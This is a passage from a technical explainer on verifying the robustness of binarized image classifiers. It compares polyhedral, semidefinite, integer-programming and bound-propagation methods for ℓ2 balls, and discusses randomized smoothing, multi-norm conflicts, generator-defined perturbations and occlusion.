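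The uncertainty about distant regions would remain. If a queued region has the wrong label, the solver must still check whether any of it lies inside the ball, which it can do exactly by solving the convex quadratic program. The number of regions also remains a problem. If 40 neurons can each change sign within the radius, there may be up to 2⁴⁰ patterns to visit, and a purely geometric search does not exploit the Boolean structure of the later layers.

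Robustness can also be viewed as a distance when the decision boundary is curved, as it is in polynomial networks. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) treats ℓ2 robustness as the problem of finding the point on the decision boundary closest to the input. The network is robust at every radius smaller than the distance to that point. Finding the point is harder on a curved boundary than on the flat pieces of a BNN's boundary.

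### Approximating the ball with flat faces

A solver restricted to linear conditions can still handle an ℓ2 ball approximately, by using a slightly larger region with flat faces. For the disc of radius 1, the four sides of the box and the four inequalities

±x₁ ± x₂ ≤ √2

form a regular octagon around it. In the earlier example, one of these inequalities limits x₁ + x₂ to 1.414, so the pre-activation is at least 0.086 and the solver returns UNSAT. Because the octagon contains the disc, the proof holds for the disc too. (In practice one would round √2 up, to 1.415 for instance, so that the octagon still contains the whole disc.)

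The corners of a regular octagon drawn around the unit disc lie 8.2% farther from the center than the disc's edge. For a regular polygon with k sides touching the disc, the corners lie at distance 1/cos(π/k), so 16 sides reduce the excess to 2.0% and 64 sides to 0.12%. If the solver returns a counterexample at distance at most 1 from the center, it is also a counterexample on the disc. If the distance is greater than 1, the query on the disc remains open, but the network fails at a radius only slightly larger.

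This direct approach becomes impractical in higher dimensions. A region described by inequalities in the pixels alone needs more than 10¹⁶⁰ faces to enclose a 784-dimensional ball to within 1%. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2001), in *On Polyhedral Approximations of the Second-Order Cone*, use auxiliary variables to describe such a region with far fewer inequalities.

They build up the length of the change two numbers at a time. One new variable stands for the length of the pair (d₁, d₂), another for the length of (d₃, d₄), and so on. Each later level combines the previous level's lengths in pairs, until a single variable stands for the length of the whole change, which must be at most r. Each step involves only two numbers, so a polygon can approximate it. An image of 784 pixels takes 783 such steps on ten levels. With 64-sided polygons, the errors on the ten levels compound to about 1.2%.

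A second idea reduces the number of constraints each polygon needs. Folding the plane along a line through the centre puts matching sides of the polygon on top of one another, so one inequality can describe both, and each further fold doubles the number of sides it describes. A 64-sided polygon then takes about 20 linear constraints instead of 64. The whole ball takes roughly 16,000, and this number grows only in proportion to the number of pixels and to the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

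With this encoding, P is linear again and the sign rules need no changes. The solver would return either a proof for the ball of radius r or a counterexample within about 1.012 · r. For most purposes this is as good as an exact answer, because the choice of r is usually arbitrary. However, the linear program in every branch would be much larger. Amir and colleagues' digit network has only 170 pre-activations after merging, so the description of the ball would be far larger than that of the network.

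It may be cheaper to add faces only where the search needs them. The solver starts with the box. If it finds a counterexample with changes c₁, …, cₙ whose length L is greater than r, it adds the inequality

c₁d₁ + … + cₙdₙ ≤ r · L

and searches again. The new face touches the ball at the point in the direction of the counterexample, so it cuts off the counterexample and no part of the ball. In the example, the box query returns (1, 1), whose length is √2. The new inequality is x₁ + x₂ ≤ √2, and the next search returns UNSAT. One extra face was enough there because the network has only one way to fail. A network with thousands of failing patterns could need at least one face for each, unless a single face happens to exclude many of them.

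## Which methods can verify ℓ2 balls, and at what cost?

Approximating the ball with flat faces keeps the signs exact. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues instead keep the ball exact and relax the signs, using semidefinite programming, which extends linear programming to problems with products of variables. On networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, their method takes between a few seconds and about a minute per image for ℓ2 balls. It can prove robustness but never returns a counterexample. Integer programming with a quadratic constraint can do both, but it often runs out of time at larger radii.

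### From a query to a minimum

Yang and colleagues write the whole query in polynomials of degree two or less. The conditions for a sign neuron, f² = 1 and f·b ≥ 0, have this form, as does the condition for the ball, d₁² + … + dₙ² ≤ r². The program minimises the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the score of one rival. Both scores are weighted sums of the last layer's signs, so the margin is linear. If the smallest margin is positive, the correct label scores higher than the rival everywhere in the ball.

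Finding the exact minimum is as hard as the original query, so the method computes a lower bound instead. It replaces every product of two variables with a new variable. For example, replacing f² with F turns the condition f² = 1 into F = 1. This makes all the conditions linear, but they no longer require F to equal f².

A semidefinite program restores part of the connection between the new variables and the products they replace. A square such as (1 + 2x − 3f)² is never negative, so the program requires its expansion to stay nonnegative when the new variables replace the products. There are infinitely many such squares, but requiring the matrix that holds the new variables to be positive semidefinite covers them all. Known algorithms solve these programs in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy.

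As with any relaxation, the result can't be higher than the true minimum, so a positive result proves that the rival never wins. A negative result is inconclusive because it may come from values that no input produces.

The single neuron from the previous section, f = sign(1.5 − x₁ − x₂), shows how this happens when the margin is f itself. On the disc of radius 1 around the origin, f is always +1, but even the improved relaxation described below gives a lower bound of −7/9, because its conditions only have to hold on average. At the point (0.75, 0.75), the pre-activation is 0, where the conditions also allow f = −1. This point lies outside the disc, with a squared length of 1.125. But if it has a weight of 8/9 and the origin, where f is +1, has a weight of 1/9, the average squared length is exactly 1 and the average of f is −7/9.

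For a disc of radius r, the same calculation gives 1 − 16r²/9, so the relaxation proves this neuron safe for radii below 0.75, although the true limit is 1.061.

### Why redundant conditions help

The plain conditions f² = 1 and f·b ≥ 0 make a weak relaxation. Suppose b is fixed at 1.5, so that f must be 1. The second condition becomes 1.5f ≥ 0, which f = 0 satisfies. F = 1 doesn't exclude f = 0 either, since F is now a separate variable. Yang and colleagues therefore replace f·b ≥ 0 with two conditions:

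(f + 1)·b ≥ 0 and (f − 1)·b ≥ 0

Both hold for a real sign neuron. With b = 1.5, the condition on the right forces f up to 1.

They also add conditions that look useless. Write b as s + c, where s is the weighted sum and c the bias, and let N be the largest value s can take. Then

(f + 1)·(N − s) ≥ 0 and (1 − f)·(N + s) ≥ 0

hold automatically, because none of the four factors is ever negative. In the relaxation they still matter, since the product f·s has become a variable of its own. Adding one of them to one of the earlier conditions gives

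(f − 1)·(s + c) + (f + 1)·(N − s) = (N + c)·(f + 1) − 2·(s + c) ≥ 0

The product f·s cancels, and the remaining terms rearrange to f ≥ 2b/(N + c) − 1. This is a slanted edge of the trapezoid that linear programs use, with N + c as the upper bound on b. The other slanted edge follows in the same way, so the semidefinite program implies all the constraints of the linear program.

Yang and colleagues prove that, for every network with at least two hidden layers, the plain semidefinite relaxation gives a worse lower bound than the linear program on at least one linear quantity. They also prove that, with the extra conditions, the semidefinite bound is at least as good as the linear one for every linear quantity.

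The negative theorem doesn't show that the bad quantity is a margin worth bounding. But the plain relaxation was slightly worse than the linear program on 8 of 11 random networks without zero weights. For example, on a network with 500 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the linear program gave a bound of −77.89, the plain relaxation −78.58 and the improved relaxation −27.17.

Both theorems assume the region is a box. The cancellation above doesn't depend on the region's shape, so the positive theorem should also hold for a ball if we add the same ball constraint to the linear program.

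### Keeping the program small

Yang and colleagues tested networks with 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and ten outputs. A single matrix covering all pixels and hidden neurons would have 1,785 rows, including one for constants. Most of its entries would be unnecessary, because the network's conditions only multiply a neuron by neurons or pixels in the previous layer. Two different pixels are never multiplied together, even with an ℓ2 ball, whose constraint sums the squared change in each pixel.

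The large matrix can therefore be split into 1,284 smaller, overlapping matrices. Each covers all 500 neurons of the first hidden layer plus either one pixel or one neuron of the second hidden layer. For this kind of relaxation, the split gives exactly the same bound as the single matrix.

Stronger relaxations also introduce variables for products of three or more values, and they form a sequence whose bounds approach the true minimum. Even without redundant conditions, the next relaxation in the sequence gives a bound at least as tight as the linear program's, but in unsplit form its matrix would have about 1.6 million rows for these networks. Yang and colleagues therefore worked on improving the smallest relaxation.

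Even that one can be slow. The random network with 500 inputs took 795 seconds on a 26-core server, whereas the much larger digit networks usually took under a minute on a desktop. The digit networks were probably faster because Yang and colleagues' program omits neurons that can't change sign within a small region.

### Results on 100 digits

The tests used the first 100 MNIST test images and two networks with over 95% accuracy, one with 34% of its weights equal to zero and the other with 19%. For comparison, Yang and colleagues gave Gurobi the exact problem, with a numerical margin of 10⁻⁷ around zero and a limit of 600 seconds. The table shows the ℓ2 results, with times averaged over all 100 images, including those without an answer.

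| Zero weights | ℓ2 radius | Relaxation: proofs | Exact: proofs | Exact: counterexamples | Relaxation: time | Exact: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10 | 70 | 93 | 3 | 5 s | 33 s |
| 34% | 20 | 36 | 30 | 4 | 20 s | 447 s |
| 34% | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 34 s | 556 s |
| 19% | 5 | 81 | 96 | 2 | 9 s | 3 s |
| 19% | 10 | 46 | 58 | 3 | 19 s | 273 s |
| 19% | 15 | 27 | 23 | 4 | 63 s | 476 s |

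At small radii the exact solver is clearly better. At the largest radii the relaxation proves more images robust, because the exact solver often runs out of time. The paper defines the margin against one chosen rival and doesn't specify whether these counts cover all nine rivals.

The two methods succeed on partly different images. At radius 20 on the first network, the relaxation proved 36 images and the exact solver proved 27 of those plus three others, so using both would have given 39 proofs. At radius 15 on the denser network, using both would have given 32. Running the exact solver briefly first would make sense, because it settled some images in less than a tenth of a second where the relaxation took five to ten seconds.

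Yang and colleagues report an average speedup of 11.4 times for ℓ2. Dividing the mean times in each row and averaging the six ratios gives 11.3, so they probably calculated it in a similar way. This average includes the images on which the relaxation gave no answer, which were 87 out of 100 at radius 30. On the images the relaxation did prove, results ranged from the exact solver being about 7 times faster, at radius 5 on the denser network, to the relaxation being about 26 times faster, at radius 30 on the other. The exact solver was also stopped after 600 seconds, so the time it would have needed is unknown for runs that reached the limit.

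For boxes, they report an average speedup of 4.5 times, but averaging the row ratios in the same way gives 6.2. The exact solver still proved more images robust in every test on boxes. The table also includes the linear program built from trapezoids.

| Zero weights | ℓ∞ radius | Linear program: proofs | Relaxation: proofs | Exact: proofs | Relaxation: time | Exact: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
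| 34% | 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 4 s | 0.04 s |
| 34% | 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 7 s | 1 s |
| 34% | 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 11 s | 252 s |
| 34% | 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 38 s | 428 s |
| 19% | 0.25 | 14 | 59 | 95 | 12 s | 2 s |
| 19% | 0.5 | 0 | 23 | 63 | 42 s | 221 s |
| 19% | 0.75 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 139 s | 456 s |

The linear program takes a tenth of a second or less but proves nothing at the larger radii. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for the semidefinite bounds. It also suggests using them inside an exact solver, in place of the linear bounds that Gurobi computes in each branch. Yang and colleagues propose this but haven't built it.

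They also tried boxes on a colour-image network with 3,072 inputs, 5,800 hidden neurons and 47.66% accuracy, this time with a one-hour limit. The radius was a fraction of one grey level. Of 22 correctly labelled images, the relaxation proved four robust, in 6 to 20 minutes each. The exact solver proved only one of those four robust, but it found counterexamples for 12 other images, ten of them within two seconds.

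### How large are these balls?

The reported radii are easy to misread, because the two tables use different units. Yang and colleagues scaled pixels to run from −1 to 1, so one grey level is 2/255. They multiplied box radii by 127.5, which gives grey levels, but they multiplied ℓ2 radii by 255, which gives half grey levels. An ℓ2 radius of 30 is therefore a distance of 15 grey levels, or 0.059 on a scale from 0 to 1. (If 255 is a misprint for 127.5, the distances are twice as large.)

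That distance is small. It allows one pixel to change by 15 levels out of 255, or all 784 pixels to change by about half a level each. Turning a single pixel from black to white would fall far outside the ball. Even so, the relaxation proved only 13 of the 100 images robust at this distance.

### Exact answers with a quadratic constraint

Kim and Luedtke tested their integer program with ℓ2 balls on one digit network, with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, and on ten images, one for each digit. For each image they searched for the largest radius that the solver could prove safe within an hour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

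| Version | Average ℓ2 radius proved |
|---|---|
| Separate program for each rival | 0.029 |
| Single program | 0.051 |
| With fixed phases | 0.247 |
| With fixed phases and pairs | 0.312 |

The last figure is about 80 grey levels, over five times the largest distance Yang and colleagues tested. The two results aren't directly comparable, since the networks differ and Kim and Luedtke's has fewer than half as many hidden neurons. No one has published a test of both methods on the same network. Still, the table shows how much an exact solver's performance depends on how the problem is formulated, so the 11.4-fold speedup may not hold against a better formulation.

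Most of the improvement comes from fixing phases before the search. On 22 of the ℓ2 queries, this cut the average time from 1,216 seconds to 9 and raised the number solved from 12 to 22. It made almost no difference for boxes, because they leave more phases open. A box of radius 0.03 can shift a first-layer sum over 784 pixels by up to 23.5, while a ball of radius 0.3 can shift it by at most 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. The standard integer program initially bounds each sum over all possible images, whatever the radius, so it starts without these tighter limits.

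The method computes the largest possible shift in each sum exactly to find out which first-layer phases it can fix. Under ℓ2, spreading the change evenly gives the largest shift for a given radius, since changing one pixel by two levels adds as much squared distance as changing four pixels by one. The method therefore moves every relevant pixel by the same number of levels, as far as the radius and the limits on pixel values allow, then moves as many pixels as it can by one more level.

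The restriction to whole grey levels helps a lot at small radii. Within an ℓ2 distance of 5 grey levels, which is Yang and colleagues' radius of 10, an image file can differ from the original in at most 25 pixels, because each changed pixel adds at least 1 to the squared distance, which can be at most 25. A first-layer sum can then shift by at most 25 levels, compared with 28 × 5 = 140 for continuous pixels. Some images that the semidefinite method failed to verify at this radius may be easy to verify if only real image files matter.

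### Tools that propagate bounds

The fastest general verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, pass linear bounds from layer to layer, and several accept an ℓ2 ball as input. In auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built, the user specifies the region by a norm and a radius. auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start* gives an ℓ∞ example.

These tools accept ℓ2 balls but don't use their shape well. According to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they construct their linear bounds for the box around the ball and use the ball itself only in the final minimisation. The corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the final bound can be too pessimistic by the same factor.

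Their tests on a ReLU network with about 65,000 neurons show how serious this is. The table gives verified accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly and that the tool proves robust. BICCOS belongs to the same family of tools and adds constraints.

| Method | Verified accuracy under ℓ2 |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% |
| BICCOS | 6.0% |
| Product of Lipschitz constants | 47.5% |
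| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

SDP-CROWN takes the slope of each linear bound from the usual method and uses a semidefinite relaxation of the ball to find a better constant term. It adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite program needs a matrix. It took 73 seconds per image. Chiu and colleagues consider ordinary semidefinite methods impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. Yang and colleagues' colour-image network is just under that size, with 8,872 inputs and hidden neurons in total.

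These results don't transfer directly to binarized networks. The formula in SDP-CROWN comes from splitting each value into positive and negative parts, which suits ReLU, but sign would need a new formula. The simple Lipschitz method, which did surprisingly well, can't work for sign. It multiplies limits on how much each layer can stretch a distance, and the sign function has no such limit, since a tiny change in its input can change its output by 2.

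It is also unclear whether α,β-CROWN can prove anything about sign layers. In the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers list ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and pooling as examples of supported functions, but don't mention sign. The tool has found counterexamples for the binarized traffic-sign networks, but that requires only running the network. Postovan and Erașcu note that its main developer considered that benchmark fairly complex. Before using such a tool for an ℓ2 query on a BNN, it is worth testing it on a small query known to be UNSAT.

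### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives ℓ2 guarantees without analysing the network's layers. It adds normally distributed noise to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and returns the most frequent label. This procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, built on top of the network. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the network gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is more than one half. Then the smoothed classifier's label is the same everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

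σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. When noise with σ = 1 is added to an input at the origin, the neuron f = sign(1.5 − x₁ − x₂) outputs +1 with probability 0.856. Φ⁻¹(0.856) is about 1.06, which matches the neuron's true safe radius. The match is exact only because a single straight line separates the two outputs.

The method uses only the network's labels, so the jump in the sign function causes no difficulty and large networks are no harder to analyse than small ones. But p must be estimated by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Reaching Kim and Luedtke's average of 0.312 would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 21 grey levels, and the network would have to label such noisy images consistently.

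The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the BNN. If the BNN mislabels a tiny region close to the image, the verification query is SAT, but smoothing can still certify a ball containing that region because noise may almost never land there. The certificate gives no guarantee for a BNN deployed alone. Using the smoothed classifier requires running the BNN many times for every image, and 100 runs would more than cancel the speed gained by binarizing.

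## What do norm balls leave out?

A verified ball contains every image that is close to the original in one norm. Real disturbances, such as a tilted camera or a sticker on a sign, often produce images outside the ball. Some of these images are close to the original in a different norm, and others are far from it in every norm.

### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

Nearly all pixels in MNIST digits are close to black or white, which makes ℓ∞ robustness easy to achieve. Setting each pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1 hardly alters a digit, and it undoes a change of 0.3 to any pixel that started near 0 or 1. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) added this thresholding to a convolutional network and attacked it in many ways. They also attacked the leading defence of the time, a network that Madry and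 colleagues had trained on ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives the share of test images that each network still labelled correctly.

| Network | No attack | ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | ℓ2, radius 1.5 | Any 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| With thresholded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |

Thresholding lets some ℓ2 attacks succeed with a smaller perturbation. An attacker can turn a black pixel fully white by raising it only to 0.5, so flipping nine pixels takes a distance of 1.5 (9 × 0.5² = 1.5²) instead of the 3 needed without the threshold.

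The BNNs verified by Narodytska and colleagues and by Jia and Rinard also begin by thresholding or rounding each pixel. Their ℓ∞ results are therefore weak evidence about robustness within larger ℓ2 balls, which extend outside the verified boxes.

Thresholding can also make a network too stable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a thresholded digit classifier that withstands ℓ∞ changes of up to about 0.5. Changes of that size can make people read a different digit, but thresholding restores the original image, so the classifier keeps its label. A verifier would correctly return UNSAT for the set of images within that distance, even though some of them should get a different label.

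*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that for some data no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. In the paper's data model, the label is −1 or +1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and each of many weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus noise with standard deviation 1.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.02. For the label +1, their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ change of 0.04 can lower every weak feature and move the average to −200, but it barely affects the strong feature. An ℓ1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it moves the sum of the weak ones by at most 2. A classifier that relies on only one kind of feature is therefore vulnerable to one of the attacks. Tramèr and Boneh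 prove that the error rates under the two attacks average at least one half for every classifier, so no classifier does better on this average than one that always answers +1.

They acknowledge that real data is much more complicated than this, but their experiments on digits showed a similar conflict. One attack changed pixels by up to 0.3, and the other shifted the image by up to 3 pixels and rotated it by up to 30 degrees.

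| Training | Correct under ℓ∞ attack | Correct under shifts and rotations | Correct under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Shifts and rotations | 0% | 94.6% | 0% |
| The stronger attack on each image | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |

The last column counts images that the network classifies correctly under each attack applied alone. When Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker combine the attacks, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change, the last network's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Similarly, separate proofs that a network is robust within a box and to a set of rotations would not cover a rotated image with added noise.

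Later work has reduced the conflict without removing it. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) trains networks to be provably robust in several norms at once, which also made them more robust to geometric changes and altered patches. *TaFD* (2026) derives a conflict between norm-bounded changes and colour changes from the gradients of the training loss, which helps explain why training on both can backfire.

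All the percentages above come from attacks, so the true robustness may be lower. Tramèr and Boneh found that a digit network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks had learned to threshold its pixels, which left gradient-based attacks without a useful gradient. The network seemed robust until they used attacks that need no gradients, which reduced its accuracy to about 50%. A BNN can look robust for the same reason, because a sign layer's gradient is zero almost everywhere. A complete solver avoids this problem because it doesn't search by gradient.

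### Small to a person, large in every norm

If a white vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 pixels turn black and 20 turn white, but few people would notice. The table compares the size of this change with the average radii that Kim and Luedtke's solver could prove safe in the experiments described earlier.

| Norm | Size of the shift | Average radius proved |
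|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.032 |
| ℓ2 | 6.3 | 0.312 |
| ℓ1 | 40 | 3.88 |

Faster solvers wouldn't close this gap. A box of radius 1 contains every possible image. The ℓ2 ball of radius 6.3 also contains images of other digits. Adding a bar of 20 white pixels to the top of a 1 turns it into a 7 at a distance of 4.5, so no classifier that classifies digits correctly could be robust on the whole ball.

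### A generator in front of the classifier

A solver limited to boxes can still check shifts if the box limits the amount of shift instead of the pixel values. For example, sliding the white pixel in the two-pixel image (1, 0) to the right by a fraction z of a pixel gives (1 − z, z), which a single linear layer can compute from z. Adding this layer before the classifier gives a larger network whose only input is z, and P becomes 0 ≤ z ≤ 1.

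Let the classifier be sign(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5). The two pixels always add up to 1, so the pre-activation is 0.5 for every z, and a query for the output −1 is UNSAT. The smallest box in pixel space that contains all these images is the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This box also contains the blank image (0, 0), where the output is −1, so the same query on the box is SAT.

Fog and snow have no such simple formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, therefore use a generator, a network that has learned from data how a disturbance changes images. It takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, which control the disturbance. The perturbation region is the set of images

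G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) with ‖z‖ ≤ δ

where G is the generator, and two further networks compute μ(x) and σ(x), which centre and scale the disturbance for each image. Since x is fixed in a query, only z varies.

The distribution-shift benchmark of VNN-COMP follows this design, with shear, which slants a digit, as the disturbance. The networks have 792 inputs, which is consistent with 784 pixels plus eight latent variables. Ladner and colleagues report that six tools answered all 72 queries in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

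Wu and colleagues tried to verify an ordinarily trained digit classifier on 100 correctly labelled images for each disturbance, with a limit of 20 minutes per query. The table shows for how many images they proved the classifier robust.

| Disturbance | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
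| Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |

An image without a proof may still be robust. The rows are also hard to compare because δ has no physical unit and the same value can mean a mild change in brightness but a strong shear.

The approach suits BNNs, although the classifiers in these experiments aren't binarized. A BNN with a ReLU generator in front is a partially binarized network, which the sign rules of Amir and colleagues can handle. Image generators usually end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, which Reluplex cannot represent exactly. Wu and colleagues enclose it between linear bounds and tighten them whenever the solver returns a false counterexample. If the BNN begins by thresholding each pixel at 0.5, the sigmoid could be left out and the threshold moved to 0, because the sigmoid is increasing and equals 0.5 at 0.

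With a generator, a property can also describe the physical world. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator turns an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway into a camera image, which a second network uses to steer the aircraft. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two for its surroundings.

### Camera motion in pixel bounds

MetaRoom, the camera-motion benchmark, projects a dense three-dimensional map of points in a room onto the image as the camera moves slightly. The lowest and highest values of each pixel form the box that the verifier receives, so the query contains no generator.

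Any tool that accepts boxes can use this benchmark, and the best ones solved 99 of its 100 queries in 2026. As in the two-pixel example, the box contains many images that no camera position produces, because it lets 5,376 pixel values vary independently while the camera only moves along or around a single axis. A proof still covers the real motion if the bounds are correct, but a counterexample may show an impossible view.

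The motions are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction, or 0.00025 degrees. Covering a one-centimetre movement along one axis would take 500 such boxes. The benchmark's description gives no reason for these radii, but a larger movement would shift edges across pixels and quickly widen the box.

### What the guarantee depends on

A proof with a generator covers only the images that the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues note this limit and suggest inspecting the generated images and counterexamples. If a counterexample looks like a realistic slanted digit, the error is in the classifier, but if it looks unrealistic, the generator needs more training.

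Even a good generator rarely reproduces a real image exactly. According to the theory that Wu and colleagues rely on, under favourable training conditions there is, with high probability, some z that generates an image within a small distance β of the real one. This is not enough for a proof about the real image, especially in a BNN, where a tiny change can flip a sign. One remedy is to let each generated pixel vary by up to β in either direction, which gives a small box containing every image within an ℓ2 distance of β from the generated one. These variations are extra inputs that also have simple bounds, but they make the query harder.

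For camera motion, the guarantee depends on the map of the room and on whether the pixel bounds hold at every camera position in the range.

### Occlusion

Postovan and Erașcu mention partly hidden signs as a reason to verify their traffic-sign networks, but their benchmark tests only ℓ∞ boxes. Goyal and Dutta study occlusion of BNN inputs. An occlusion covers a rectangular window of fixed size anywhere in the image. In a non-uniform occlusion, each pixel in the window can take any value from 0 to 255 independently of the others, while in a uniform one, all of them take the same value. The network is robust if no combination of window position and pixel values changes the label it assigns to the image.

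For a given window position, non-uniform occlusion is an ordinary box query, because P fixes the pixels outside the window and lets each pixel inside it take any value from 0 to 255. The extended Reluplex could therefore check a 5 × 5 window on a 28 × 28 image with 576 queries, one for each position.

Goyal and Dutta prove that checking non-uniform occlusion is NP-complete. They reuse the earlier network that evaluates a Boolean formula and add a first layer that turns each pixel into one of the formula's variables, with value −1 if the pixel is below 127.5 and +1 otherwise. The original image has the label −1, so an occlusion changes the label exactly when its pixels encode an assignment that makes the formula true.

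The window in this construction covers the whole image, so the proof doesn't show that verification is hard for small windows. With a 2 × 2 window, only four inputs vary, and 50 first-layer neurons divide their possible values into at most 251,176 regions, which a solver could check one by one. For any fixed window size, the number of regions grows polynomially with the number of first-layer neurons.

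Uniform occlusion is easy even for large windows. At a fixed position, the pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is

m·c + q

where m is the sum of its weights inside the window, and q collects its bias and the contribution of the uncovered pixels. If m is not zero, the neuron changes sign only once, at c = −q/m. The later layers receive only these signs, so the network's output can change only at these breakpoints and is constant between them.

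Goyal and Dutta's example has six pixels, four of them covered, and two first-layer neurons with pre-activations 2c + 2 and 2c + 3. The breakpoints are −1 and −1.5. Working through the printed weights gives these labels (the paper's own table contains slips):

| Colour c | First-layer signs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| below −1.5 | −1, −1 | 3 |
| from −1.5 to just below −1 | −1, +1 | 1 |
| −1 or above | +1, +1 | 3 |

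The original image has label 3, so only a narrow range of colours in the middle changes the label. Trying only a very dark and a very bright patch would miss this range. The range is negative, and real pixel values can't be, so this network is robust to real colours at this position.

To check a position, the algorithm computes the breakpoints and runs the network on one colour from each interval. The printed version tests every breakpoint and one colour below the smallest, which works if every m is positive but can fail if any m is negative. For a single neuron with pre-activation 5 − c, it would test 5 and 4.9, where the output is +1, and never try a colour above 5, where the output is −1. To fix this, the algorithm can test every breakpoint, one colour between each neighbouring pair, and one colour beyond each end. With N first-layer neurons, that takes at most 2N + 1 runs per position.

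The printed running time also needs correcting, because it multiplies the sizes of all the layers, a product that would grow exponentially with depth. One run takes time roughly proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring layers' sizes, so the conclusion that the algorithm takes polynomial time still holds.

The paper reports no experiments, but the digit network of Amir and colleagues suggests that the method could be practical. Its first sign layer has 50 neurons, so each rectangle needs at most 101 runs. A 28 × 28 image contains 164,836 rectangles of all sizes and positions, so a complete check of one image takes fewer than 17 million runs of a small network.

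The argument extends to other disturbances with a single parameter. For example, if fog blends an image x with a fixed grey image g to give (1 − c)·x + c·g, each first-layer pre-activation is again linear in c, so the same algorithm gives an exact answer.

### The case for norm balls

These richer regions all require someone to decide in advance what the disturbance looks like. A norm ball avoids that choice because it covers every change below a certain size, whether from sensor noise, a compression error or an attacker who chooses the worst change available. Wu and colleagues accept that norm-bounded regions are useful against malicious attacks, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the norm ball as "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

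A norm ball is also precise. Anyone can check whether an image lies inside it by measuring one distance, whereas checking whether a photograph belongs to a generator's region means searching for a z that reproduces it. Norm balls make results easier to compare too, because an ℓ∞ radius of 8 grey levels means the same for every classifier of 8-bit images, while the meaning of δ = 0.1 can change when someone retrains the generator.
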